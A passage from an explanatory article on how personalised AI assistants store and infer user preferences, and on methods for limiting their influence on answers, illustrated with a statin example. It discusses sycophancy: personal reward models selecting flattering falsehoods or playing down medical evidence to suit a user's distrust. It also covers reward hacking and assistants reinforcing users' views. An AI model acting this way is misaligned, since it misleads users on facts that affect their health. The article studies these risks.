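# Limiting how far an AI assistant's inferred user preferences shape its behaviour

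## How a personalised assistant forms and uses a picture of its user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely next word. At first, these programs treated all users alike and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Personalisation means changing an assistant's behaviour for one user based on information about that user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a small change to a formula. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word $w_t$ a probability that depends on the words before it, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where $U_i$ stands for whatever the system holds about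 user $i$.

Most large assistants now remember information about their users by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans, and off for business accounts until an owner enables it. Microsoft turns personalisation on for signed-in Copilot users wherever it offers the feature, which excludes China, Brazil and a few other countries. Gemini's memory of past chats launched in the UK in April 2026, on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and Google did the same in Canada. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's memory of past chats to free users. Those who already had memory turned on got it automatically, except in most of Europe, where they were prompted first. So assistants probably store descriptions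 of many people who have never opened a settings menu.

### One user, three preferences

Suppose an assistant has stored that a user likes short answers, is vegetarian and distrusts statins, prescription drugs that lower cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack and stroke. The user asks whether to stop taking a statin.

The assistant may reasonably shorten its reply to suit the taste for short answers, as long as it leaves out nothing important. The vegetarian diet would matter only if the conversation turned to lowering cholesterol through food. The distrust should not change what the assistant says about the drug's effect on heart attack risk, how common the side effects are or what happens when people stop taking it, because these facts do not depend on the patient's opinion of the drug. Knowing about the distrust is still useful, since the assistant could discuss side effects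 first, or ask what the worry is, and still give the same facts.

Stored information also includes facts that aren't preferences. If the assistant had a record that the user had a heart attack two years ago, advice that ignored it would be worse. Limiting the influence of preferences doesn't require withholding such facts from the assistant, though in practice both kinds of information tend to be stored together.

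Whether a current assistant would store a note like "distrusts statins" depends on the company. Claude does not store health topics unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Microsoft tries to filter health information out of Copilot's personalisation, except in a separate optional health feature. ChatGPT is more permissive, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

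### From old conversations to a new answer

Personalised assistants learn about a user mostly from past conversations, but they also use other data. ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Meta also uses the age and gender on a person's account, and interests it infers from the posts and advertisements they view across its products.

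The system then has to condense all this into a few usable statements. In 2024, ChatGPT saved a memory only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, it has also had a background process that reviews many conversations and records what seems worth keeping, without being asked. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming" and announced a more capable version in *Dreaming* (June 2026). Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation.

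At this step, it matters a great deal whether the user stated a preference or the system inferred it. A stated preference is one that the user has expressed as a preference, for instance in an instruction or a setting. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". An inferred preference is one that the system attributes to the user from conversations, choices, ratings or similarity to other users. OpenAI counts both as preferences, and its examples include an instruction never to mention Stan again, the statement "I'm vegetarian", and living near San Francisco. The last is a fact about the user from which a wish for local suggestions is inferred.

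In the statin case, suppose the user typed the request for short answers into a settings box and mentioned being vegetarian while planning a dinner. The extraction step inferred "distrusts statins" from three questions, two about muscle pain and one about a sceptical newspaper article. A worried patient who intends to keep taking the drug might have asked the same questions. Unless the system records where each line came from, the guess will later look as reliable as the instruction.

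The system can bring what it has extracted into a later conversation in two forms. A user profile is a short text or record describing the user that the system adds to the model's input. Retrieved memory consists of passages from earlier conversations that the system adds to the input because they seem relevant to the current question. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer.

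A simplified pipeline from a research team makes it easier to see what such a selection involves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave each test user a profile with ten attributes (age, profession, physical and mental health, preferences and so on) and a collection of past conversations. When a question arrives, a routing step decides whether it calls for memory at all. If so, the system converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which point in similar directions when two texts deal with similar things. It then ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the question $q$ and each passage $h$,

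$$\text{similarity}(q,h) = \frac{q^{\top}h}{\|q\|\,\|h\|},$$

and puts the top few, three in the main experiments, in front of the question. The profile goes in as well, after a much simpler procedure: the system adds all of it, whatever the question. With both switched on, the search uses the profile and the question together, so the profile also affects which memories come back.

This process gives a slightly awkward result for the statin question. The vegetarian diet is included with the rest of the profile, whether or not it is relevant. The old conversations about muscle pain and the sceptical article very likely rank highest, since they are about statins. Similarity of subject is a fair test of whether a passage relates to the question, but not of whether it should influence the answer. Here, retrieval is most likely to find the preference that should have the least effect on the facts.

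The model then receives the profile, memories and question as a single text and writes its answer from all of it. Nothing in this arrangement fixes how much any one line affects the answer. The words "likes short answers" might only shorten the reply, or might also make the model omit a warning. Similarly, "distrusts statins" might soften the tone or bias the account of the evidence. The user can't easily check afterwards which of these happened. ChatGPT may list sources beneath a personalised response, but OpenAI cautions that they may not show every factor that shaped it.

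### The unpersonalised answer

To find out how stored information about a user changed an answer, one has to ask the same model the same question without that information. The result is the unpersonalised answer. Wang and colleagues write an answer as $\hat{r}_s = f_\theta(q \mid c_s)$, where the model $f_\theta$ and the question $q$ stay fixed while the context $c_s$ varies. The context may be empty or contain the profile, the retrieved memories, or both. Any difference between the answers then comes from the context or from chance. Chance matters because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and so give different answers to the same question. For this reason, the team sampled each personalised answer twenty times in one of their tests.

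Ordinary users can roughly compare an assistant's responses with and without personalization. Google has been introducing a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a Gemini response, and ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" setting.

OpenAI's demonstrations show why people might want the personalised version. Asked what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gave a generic checklist and left the user to work out compatibility. With memory, it named a trigger that fitted the user's camera housing and one of their two flash units. This large gain comes from facts about equipment. A second demonstration, planning a few free days in Singapore, relies much more on taste. The personalised plan has more wildlife and fewer crowds, but it also advises against Sentosa, the resort island, and rates hawker centres, the local food halls,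 less highly. The unpersonalised plan had recommended both. OpenAI presents the personalised plan as an improvement, and it may well be one for that traveller, though they also hear less about what most visitors go to see.

The unpersonalised answer is only a point of comparison. It can still be wrong, about statins for example, and it isn't neutral, because the model's general manner already reflects some people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2024 that these people were typically fewer than a hundred paid raters working under guidelines from a few developers. Limiting personalisation means falling back on those defaults.

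### Training on feedback, and steering

The methods described so far change what goes into the model, but developers can also personalise the model itself by training it on feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to score answers the way the people did. They then adjust the assistant's internal parameters so that its answers score higher. Companies mostly pool feedback from many people to set the defaults for everyone, but Kirk and colleagues pointed out that the same method could use feedback from a single user. A preference learned this way is hard to inspect because the model's billions of parameters contain no separate entry, such as "distrusts statins", that a user could find and delete as they could in a list of memories.

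Steering shifts the probabilities of the possible next words at each step as the model writes, for example towards continuations that a reward model scores highly for this user. A separate procedure does this, so the model's parameters do not change and the input need not mention the user. Unlike a sentence in a profile, steering gives the developer a number to adjust to strengthen or weaken the effect.

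Conversations can be used in more than one of these ways, and the companies let users control them separately. Microsoft lets people opt out of having their Copilot chats used for training while keeping personalisation on. OpenAI also has a separate setting for training, so turning off memory does not opt a user's chats out of training.

### The case for a bound

A bound limits when inferred preferences may change the assistant's behaviour, what they may change, or how strongly. For the statin question, it might keep the diet out of the input, let the profile affect length and tone but not medical claims, or cap how much the whole answer may differ from the unpersonalised one. The argument for such a limit has four premises.

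1. Inferred preferences are fallible.
2. Fitting answers closely to them can make the answers worse.
3. Some behaviour should not depend on the user's wishes.
4. The assistant can change the preferences it measures.

An assistant's inferences about its user can be wrong. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests personalised assistants on social-media records in which only about 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. Nearly 64% of the recorded events were skips, which may mean that the user disliked something or just ran out of time. The team therefore drew no conclusion from a single skip, and accepted a lasting preference only after 20 explicit acts or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering views. They set these thresholds by trial on their own data, and a sentence in a chat is much stronger evidence than a skipped video, so the same numbers don't apply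 to chat assistants. Even so, three questions about statins seem rather weak evidence by comparison. Correct inferences can also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is back home in California, asks for takeaway food, and gets a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore.

The fallibility of these inferences is a weak argument on its own for limiting personalisation. It supports better inference, or caution in proportion to the evidence, but a company could accept it and still plan to personalise without limit once its inferences were good enough. The claim that fitting answers closely to the user makes them worse is a stronger argument, because it can hold even when the profile is accurate. For example, a vegetarian who asks about stopping a heart drug doesn't need a paragraph on lentils. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models and found that, on average, profiles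 and memories made them use more irrelevant personal details, offer a narrower range of options and agree unduly with the user more often. Experiments are needed to show how large these effects are and whether they can be avoided without losing benefits like the one in the underwater-camera example.

Experiments cannot settle whether some behaviour should be independent of what the user wants. Suppose a user's distrust of statins is real, firmly held and correctly recorded, and the user would be happier with an answer that confirmed it. The premise is that the assistant should still give the same facts. Few people would object to this for medical facts, but not all behaviour can be protected from the user's preferences, and Kirk and colleagues treat where to draw the line and who should draw it as open questions. Companies already draw some of these lines without consulting the user. Anthropic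 does not let Claude save a person's criminal history or immigration status to memory, even on request, and OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even for people who have turned memory off.

The remaining premise is that the assistant can change the user's preferences, which the other three premises take as given. If the assistant goes along with the user's distrust of the drug, the user may become more suspicious and return with more sceptical questions. The extraction step records those questions as further evidence of distrust, and the next answer leans slightly further towards it. The stored preference is then accurate partly because the assistant helped to create it. Kirk and colleagues point to earlier research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on video and shopping sites, in which individuals' tastes grew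 more uniform over time as the system fed their own choices back to them. Whether conversation with an assistant has the same effect is a separate question, and it is harder to study because researchers must follow people for long enough to see them change.

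## Inferring preferences from a user's behaviour and from similar users

A stored note such as "distrusts statins" is a guess about a person. Much of the research on personalised assistants represents such guesses numerically, by fitting a reward model to one person's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers can then work out how much can be inferred from a handful of choices, and where the inference goes wrong even though the calculations are correct.

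### From choices to scores

Most of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The chance that someone chooses $y$ over another answer $y'$ then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

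The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of any size between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability never reaches 100%, so the model allows for people who choose carelessly or would choose differently tomorrow. Developers fit the model by adjusting $r$ to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

Ordinary training uses a single $r$ for everyone. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that this leads to "preference mediocrity", where the model suits a hypothetical average user but hardly any real one. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model that learns from their pooled choices will become direct with everyone. Even fewer people are well served when several traits are considered together.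 If people split 60 to 40 on three unrelated traits, such as directness, formality and level of detail, only about 22% of them are in the majority on all three. With ten such traits, the share drops below 1%.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much is lost by averaging users' preferences. Let $p_h$ be the chance that user $h$ prefers the first of two answers. A system that doesn't know who is asking can please at most a share $\max(\mathbb{E}[p_h],\,1-\mathbb{E}[p_h])$ of its users. A system that knows the user can reach $\mathbb{E}[\max(p_h,\,1-p_h)]$, which is never smaller. If 51% of people firmly prefer one answer and 49% firmly prefer the other, the first figure is 51% and the second is 100%.

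The two figures are equal when everyone leans the same way. Barreto and colleagues show that when all users have identical preferences, a personal model gains nothing and may need more training data to do equally well. So the averaging argument is strong for length or formality, where people differ, and weak where they mostly want the same thing. Gârbacea also criticises averaging for ignoring context, since an engineer fixing live software and a student new to the subject want different explanations. This seems less convincing, because the reward $r(x,y)$ already depends on the question, and the engineer and the student will usually ask different questions.

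### A few weights per user

Training a separate reward model for each user works poorly because one person supplies too little data. Developers typically need thousands of comparisons to train a reward model. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so fifteen choices carry at most fifteen bits, while even a small reward model has hundreds of millions of parameters. The model can fit all fifteen choices and still fail to predict the sixteenth reliably. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a way that is typical of the field. All users' adjustments to the model share one common component, so only a small remainder has to be learned from each user's own data.

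The simplest version of the idea writes a user's reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

All users share the features $\phi_j$, and each user $u$ has a short list of weights, $w_u$. If $\phi_1$ measured brevity and $\phi_2$ formality, a user with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would like short answers and mildly dislike formal ones.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that doesn't require anyone to name the features of answers in advance. PReF learns them from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each entry records which answer the user chose. It looks for short lists of numbers, one for each user and one for each pair, that reproduce the table when multiplied together. The team asked GPT-4 to label the features afterwards, and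 the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. On one of the two datasets, using more than six features brought little improvement, so the fifteen bits now have to determine about six numbers. Many different sets of weights could explain the user's answers so far, so PReF next asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain across those sets. With this method, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to randomly chosen questions. Separate models for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform equally well.

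Much of the preference data in these tests came from a language model. For a dataset called Attributes, the team invented 84 users with two traits each (such as a liking for concise answers) and had a language model make their choices. The other dataset, PRISM, contains comparisons of language models' answers made by about 1,500 real people around the world. PReF needs several people's judgements of the same pair of answers, which PRISM lacks, so the team used a language model to guess the missing ones.

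With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10 to 15% higher than a single shared reward model on a standard measure of how well scores separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. On PRISM, its answers won 76.7% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Answers that followed participants' own written instructions won only 61.9%. PReF's lead could mean that five choices reveal more about people than their stated preferences do. It may also partly reflect a language model's predictions of what such people like, because the model judged these comparisons and had made many of the choices that PReF learned from.

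Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a version of that answer fitted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the fitted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is decent evidence that the method does something useful for real people. However, no volunteer saw an answer fitted to somebody else, so they may have preferred some of the fitted versions for changes that most people would have liked.

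Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same design at about the same time. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten choices from each of 500 new users, the method predicted further choices correctly about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten choices in their input, did no better than chance. Their result is a poor guide to how well a current model would infer an ordinary taste from a prompt, because both models date from 2024 and few people have settled preferences about features such as the number of adverbs.

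The same team worked out how many people must contribute comparisons before the results carry over to strangers. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the possible error grows roughly with the square root of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\text{variation within raters}}{n}+\text{variation between raters}\right).$$

More comparisons per rater reduce only the first part, while more raters reduce both. The best way to spread a fixed number of comparisons is therefore to collect one each from as many people as possible. This works well for learning the shared features, but learning one user's weights requires several choices from that user. A company with millions of users may know very little about most of them, so it has to supplement what it knows with information from other people.

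### The pull towards a group

A user cluster is a group of users whom a system treats as having similar preferences, so that data from some inform its predictions about others. Suppose a user's own choices suggest a weight of 1.5 on brevity, while the average in their cluster is 0.3. A simple rule mixes the two according to the number of observations $n$:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{n}{n+10}\,w_{\text{user}} + \frac{10}{n+10}\,w_{\text{group}}.$$

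After 5 observations, the user's own figure has a weight of one third, and the estimate is $\tfrac13(1.5)+\tfrac23(0.3)=0.7$. After 40, its weight is four fifths, and the estimate is $0.8(1.5)+0.2(0.3)=1.26$. If two answers differ only by one unit of brevity, the system would predict that the user picks the shorter one 67% of the time after 5 observations and 78% after 40. The prediction would be 57% using the group's figure alone and 82% using the user's own figure alone.

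The 10 in the formula depends on how noisy a single choice is compared with the real differences between members of the cluster. It should be larger, making the pull stronger, if the members hardly differ, and smaller if the cluster is a loose collection of people. For someone who picked short answers five times by chance, 0.7 is a better estimate than 1.5, but it is a worse one for someone who really does care that much about brevity. The system can't tell them apart until they have made more choices.

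Meta reward modelling, the method of Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *One Adapts to Any*, also keeps people who have made few choices close to a common starting point. It does this by learning shared starting weights that should predict a new user's other choices well after one small adjustment to their first few. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy for new users on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. A single model for everyone reached 64.2%, so independent fitting was less accurate than not personalising at all.

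P-GenRM uses explicit clusters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, a team mostly at Alibaba, use a language model as the reward model. It reads the user's past choices and the current question, writes a description of what this person probably wants here, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each candidate answer against them. The clusters are built out of these descriptions:

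1. The system turns each description into an embedding, so that similar preferences lie close together.
2. The k-means procedure groups the descriptions. It places a number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its descriptions, and repeats. The team used 50 centres, which it calls prototypes, because more of them added little information.
3. Training then refines the prototypes. Each prototype, together with relevant parts of a user's history, has to predict which of two answers the user chose, and it shifts so that these predictions improve.
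4. Each description moves to whichever prototype is now nearest.

The third step needs a restraint, because a prototype could drift to wherever it best predicts a few members' choices and stop describing the rest. Training therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda_{1}\|a_j-\mu_j\|^2 + \lambda_{2}\|a_j-p_j\|^2.$$

The first term is Bradley-Terry again, where $\Delta$ is the gap in score between the chosen answer and the rejected one. The second penalises the distance between the prototype $a_j$ and the mean $\mu_j$ of its members. The third penalises the distance between the prototype and $p_j$, its position before the latest update, so that the prototype can move only gradually. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty. The penalties stabilise the centre of a group but don't limit how far an assistant may adapt its answers to one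 user.

P-GenRM scores an answer by averaging several scores based on the user's own preferences, averaging several others based on the most similar users, and adding the two averages. The two averages count equally no matter how many choices the user has made. In this respect the method is cruder than the $n/(n+10)$ rule, which relies less on the group as evidence about the individual accumulates.

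### How accurate the inferences are

The two 2026 papers report how often their models pick the answer a person preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the result for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which treats all users alike.

| Choices to predict | Method | Personalised | Unpersonalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | P-GenRM | 72.7% | 67.2% |
| PRISM, filtered | P-GenRM | 65.3% | 63.3% |
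| PRISM | Meta reward modelling | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Meta reward modelling | 69.7% | 68.1% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The Chatbot Arena and PRISM rows aren't fully comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used versions of both datasets that other researchers had filtered for difficult cases where personal taste matters. P-GenRM rose to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM with 16 scores from the user's own preferences and 8 from similar users.

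Knowing the user helps less than one might expect. On PRISM, where people had an average of six conversations each, Cai and colleagues found that most rival methods of personalisation were no better than the unpersonalised model. Their own method was better by 0.9 percentage points, but part of that gain came from a newer starting model. With the older model most rivals used, it scored 64.9%, half a point ahead. P-GenRM shows larger gains, but not all of them come from information about the user, because it also writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer and the ordinary reward model doesn't.

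These results look small next to the 15 to 30% improvement that Gârbacea cites from LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language models. But LaMP measures how well a model performs tasks for a user, while the table shows how well methods predict which answer a user would choose, and a method could do well at one and badly at the other. The table is more relevant to the claim that systems can now work out what someone prefers from a few choices.

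An accuracy of 65% may also be closer to the best possible result than it appears. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people do not always pick the answer with the higher score. If the typical gap between two answers' scores were 1, even a system that knew the user's weights exactly would be right only 73% of the time. To find the actual maximum accuracy, researchers would have to show the same people the same pairs twice and measure how often they repeated their choice.

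### Users who do not fit their cluster

Accuracy averaged over all users doesn't show which users the inference fails for. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of P-GenRM that scored answers only by the preferences of the eight most similar users, without the user's own. Accuracy dropped to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena, no better than the unpersonalised model, and to 57.7% on PRISM, clearly worse than that model. Similar users' preferences helped only when combined with the user's own, and then modestly. Adding eight similar users to 16 individual scores raised accuracy by about two points on Chatbot Arena, barely more than the margin of error, and by about one and a half on PRISM. Adding 16 instead of eight made the results worse than adding none, presumably because the extra users were less similar.

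Cai and colleagues looked at the tenth of PRISM users whose choices their method predicted worst. Accuracy for this group was about 38%, well below chance, and rival methods did worse still. Luck could explain much of this low score, because picking out the worst-scoring users afterwards also picks out the unlucky ones. If the method were 65% accurate for every user, and each had ten test choices, the bottom tenth would still average about 37% by luck alone. These methods may well systematically misread some people, but this figure doesn't establish how many.

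The pull towards the group harms an unusual user most on matters where they have made no choices, because with $n=0$ the rule above gives only the group mean. The worried patient from the statin example asks sceptical questions about the drug but intends to keep taking it. A system might group this patient with people who reject conventional medicine, and then assume the patient shares their views on vaccines, which the patient has never mentioned. Such guesses can also affect which options an assistant leaves out, as discussed later under narrower answers.

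### A taste for agreement or a taste for correct answers

Suppose the statin user has said several times that the drug can cause muscle pain, and each time picked an answer that agreed with him over one that denied it. Since he was right, we can't tell from these choices alone whether he picked the answers because they agreed with him or because they were correct.

Each answer has one feature for agreement with the user and one for correctness, with weights $w_a$ and $w_c$. In every pair so far, the answer that agreed with the user was also the correct one, so it led by one unit on both features. The gap in reward was therefore $w_a+w_c$, and we can infer only this sum from his choices. Now he falsely claims that statins do nothing to prevent heart attacks. The agreeing answer leads by one unit on agreement but trails by one on correctness, so the gap becomes $w_a-w_c$. The table shows three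 users who would have made the same choices until this point.

| Weight on agreement | Weight on correctness | Picks the agreeing answer when his claim is true | Picks it when his claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

More data of the same kind will not help, since a thousand true remarks about muscle pain would fit all three rows equally well. PReF, like many statistical methods, penalises large weights, so among rows that fit equally well it favours the middle one, which splits the credit evenly. A user who cares only about the truth would then get a reward model that gives the same score to correcting him and to telling him what he wants to hear.

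PReF would tend to test the user on a false claim, because it chooses pairs of answers on which the possible weights disagree most. This test works only if the user knows the claim is false. If he sincerely believes that statins do nothing, he will pick the answer that agrees with him because he thinks it is correct, and his choice will look the same as that of someone who wants flattery. Choices alone therefore can't show whether a person wants the right answer even when it contradicts them. To learn that, one could ask the user directly, observe how they react when they later discover a mistake, or check the claims against an outside source.

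Barreto and colleagues warn that personal reward models could encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they need correction. They want the people who collect preference data to separate real disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts. They also note that their reward model only selects among answers that an ordinary language model has written. If all of those answers are accurate, the user's weights can affect little more than style. This is a sensible protection, but if one of forty candidates is a flattering falsehood, a reward model with a high weight on agreement will select it.

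### Preferences that change with the task or the mood

A person's sincere choices may also reflect a preference that doesn't last. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who likes brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in relaxed conversation. A single weight on brevity will be too high for relaxed conversation if most of the recorded choices were made while driving, and wrong for both situations if the choices come equally from each. Gârbacea's complaint about the average user applies here too, except that the average is over one person's situations.

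The number of observations can be misleading here too. If a user makes forty choices on one stressful afternoon, the $n/(n+10)$ rule wrongly treats them as forty independent pieces of evidence about what the user usually likes, and so gives them four fifths of the weight.

Gârbacea considers the objection that a system adapting to unstable preferences might amplify noise and behave erratically. Preferences shift with mood, context and the wording of a question, and people often choose something other than what they say they want. She replies that this instability calls for "more sophisticated modeling, not less personalization". In her view, communication style, level of expertise and subjects of interest change slowly, while urgency, tolerance for risk and the depth of information a person wants depend on the situation. She thinks a good system would tell these apart, adapt to each at its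 own speed, and hold back when its inferences are uncertain.

Some evidence supports her view. Zhang and colleagues compared P-GenRM, which writes a new description of the user for each question, with SynthesizeMe, an earlier method that gives each user one fixed description. When OpenAI's o3 predicted which answer the user would prefer, its accuracy on PRISM was 63.9% with the adaptive descriptions and 58.5% with the fixed ones. On Chatbot Arena the difference was smaller, 69.1% against 67.7%. The two methods differ in other ways, so adaptivity may not account for all of these gains. Cai and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same, and note that existing datasets mostly give only a snapshot of each person.

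The reply has a drawback that Gârbacea doesn't discuss. Suppose the user with 40 observations made them in eight different situations, five in each. A system that models the situations separately has only five observations for each, so the estimate in the earlier example falls from 1.26 back to 0.7, and two thirds of it now comes from the group. The more carefully a system distinguishes between one person's moods and tasks, the more it has to rely on data from other people, which personalisation was supposed to avoid. More data would solve this, but most users will never make hundreds of explicit comparisons. Her division is also hard to apply to the most common example in this literature, the taste for short answers, which could be a lasting preference about style or a temporary need for less depth.

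### Overfitting and extremes

Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may overfit to those judgments and amplify extreme preferences. This can easily happen with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a user picked the shorter answer in all five comparisons, and the answers differed by one unit of brevity each time. The probability of those choices is $\sigma(w)^5$, which keeps rising as the weight $w$ on brevity grows. Without a penalty on large weights or a pull towards other users' weights, the best-fitting weight is infinite, and the model predicts that the user will always prefer the shorter answer.

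They also expect personalisation to worsen reward hacking, in which an assistant finds answers that score highly without giving the user what they want. Basing the score on only a few choices makes this easier. Their suggestions include penalties that tie users' models to one another, feedback from more varied sources, and constraints that encourage diversity. They haven't tested any of this on an assistant's behaviour, because their experiments only predict choices and don't generate answers.

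Even an accurate weight can lead to extreme behaviour. A user with a weight of 0.4 on brevity would pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give this user the shorter one every time, including the 40% of cases where they would have chosen the longer one.

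## Limiting how strongly inferred preferences change an answer

An assistant doesn't always have to give its highest-scoring answer. Developers can give the user's inferred preferences less weight in the score, penalise the personalised model for departing from the answers it would give without personalisation, or cap a measured harm, such as the share of answers that mislead.

We can compare these limits with a small example. A user who seems to distrust statins asks whether to stop taking one. With no information about the user, the model gives a balanced answer with probability 0.8 and one that plays down the evidence for the drug with probability 0.2. The user's inferred preferences favour the second answer by 2 points.

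### A weight on the user's preferences

The simplest limit splits an answer's score into two parts and puts a weight $\lambda$ on one of them:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{shared}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_u(x,y).$$

The shared reward is the same for all users. A system can learn the user-specific reward $r_u$ from each user's choices, for instance as the weighted sum that Cai and colleagues use. At $\lambda=0$ the assistant ignores the user's preferences, and at $\lambda=1$ it counts them in full.

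Suppose the shared reward favours the balanced answer by 3 points and the inferred preference favours the misleading answer by 2. With the preference weighted by $\lambda=1$, the balanced answer leads by 1. If the user then asks more sceptical questions and the system raises its estimate of the preference to 4 points, the misleading answer leads by 1 with $\lambda$ unchanged. Estimates can easily grow like this when a user has made only a few choices and all of them favour the same kind of answer. Fixing $\lambda$ therefore doesn't limit how far the inferred preference can move the assistant's behaviour.

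Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculated how large a shared penalty for unsafe actions must be to always outweigh users' individual preferences. They assume that users want different things but all attach the same penalty $K$ to unsafe actions. Every user then prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one if $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest absolute value of the user-specific reward, where $L$ is the number of steps. For a single answer ($L = 1$) and a user-specific reward between −1 and 1, $K$ must be more than 2. A developer can therefore guarantee that the shared penalty outweighs individual preferences only if the size of the user-specific reward is limited.

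The shared reward also has to be learned from people's pooled choices, which reflect more than the preferences they have in common. Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated movement tasks, such as running without entering forbidden areas. They learned one reward from the whole crowd's choices and added it, with weights from 0.1 to 1.0, to the reward for a new task. Averaged over all the weights, the agents committed 35% as many safety violations as agents trained on the task alone. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the figure was 45%. The results depended heavily on the weight. In the unbalanced case, a weight of 0.1 left many tasks unsafe, while a weight of 0.9 made them safe but gave good results only on tasks that resembled the majority's. An assistant might have the same problem. If its shared reward reflects the majority's liking for blunt answers, lowering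 $\lambda$ protects the medical facts but also makes the assistant blunter with everyone.

Lin and Brown's own method learns a set of behaviours from the crowd rather than adding rewards together. Each behaviour respects the shared safety rule, and the agent can pursue the new task only by choosing among them. This cut violations to 2 or 3% of the task-only level, while the agents scored 92 or 93% as well as agents that knew the true safety rule.

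Lin and Brown also ran a very small language test, with one request about pets and three kinds of response, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Agents trained only on the task chose a harmful response 24% of the time. Adding the crowd's reward at a weight of 0.25 reduced this only to 22%, while choosing among learned behaviours reduced it to zero. The task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75, which is roughly the best an agent can score if it never picks a harmful response, because half the tests offered a harmful response against a harmless one, and the harmful one presumably ranked higher in about half of those. A computer generated all the preferences in these experiments, and they leave open whether real people's choices contain such a clean common rule.

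### A penalty for departing from the unpersonalised answer

Instead of weighting the score, a developer can penalise the personalised model for behaving differently from the unpersonalised one. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the unpersonalised model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the personalised model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the personalised model often gives answers that the unpersonalised one rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

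The developer then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises the average user-specific reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. (The shared reward drops out because the unpersonalised model has already been through training on it.) Putting everything under one logarithm gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_u(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_u(y)/\beta}}.$$

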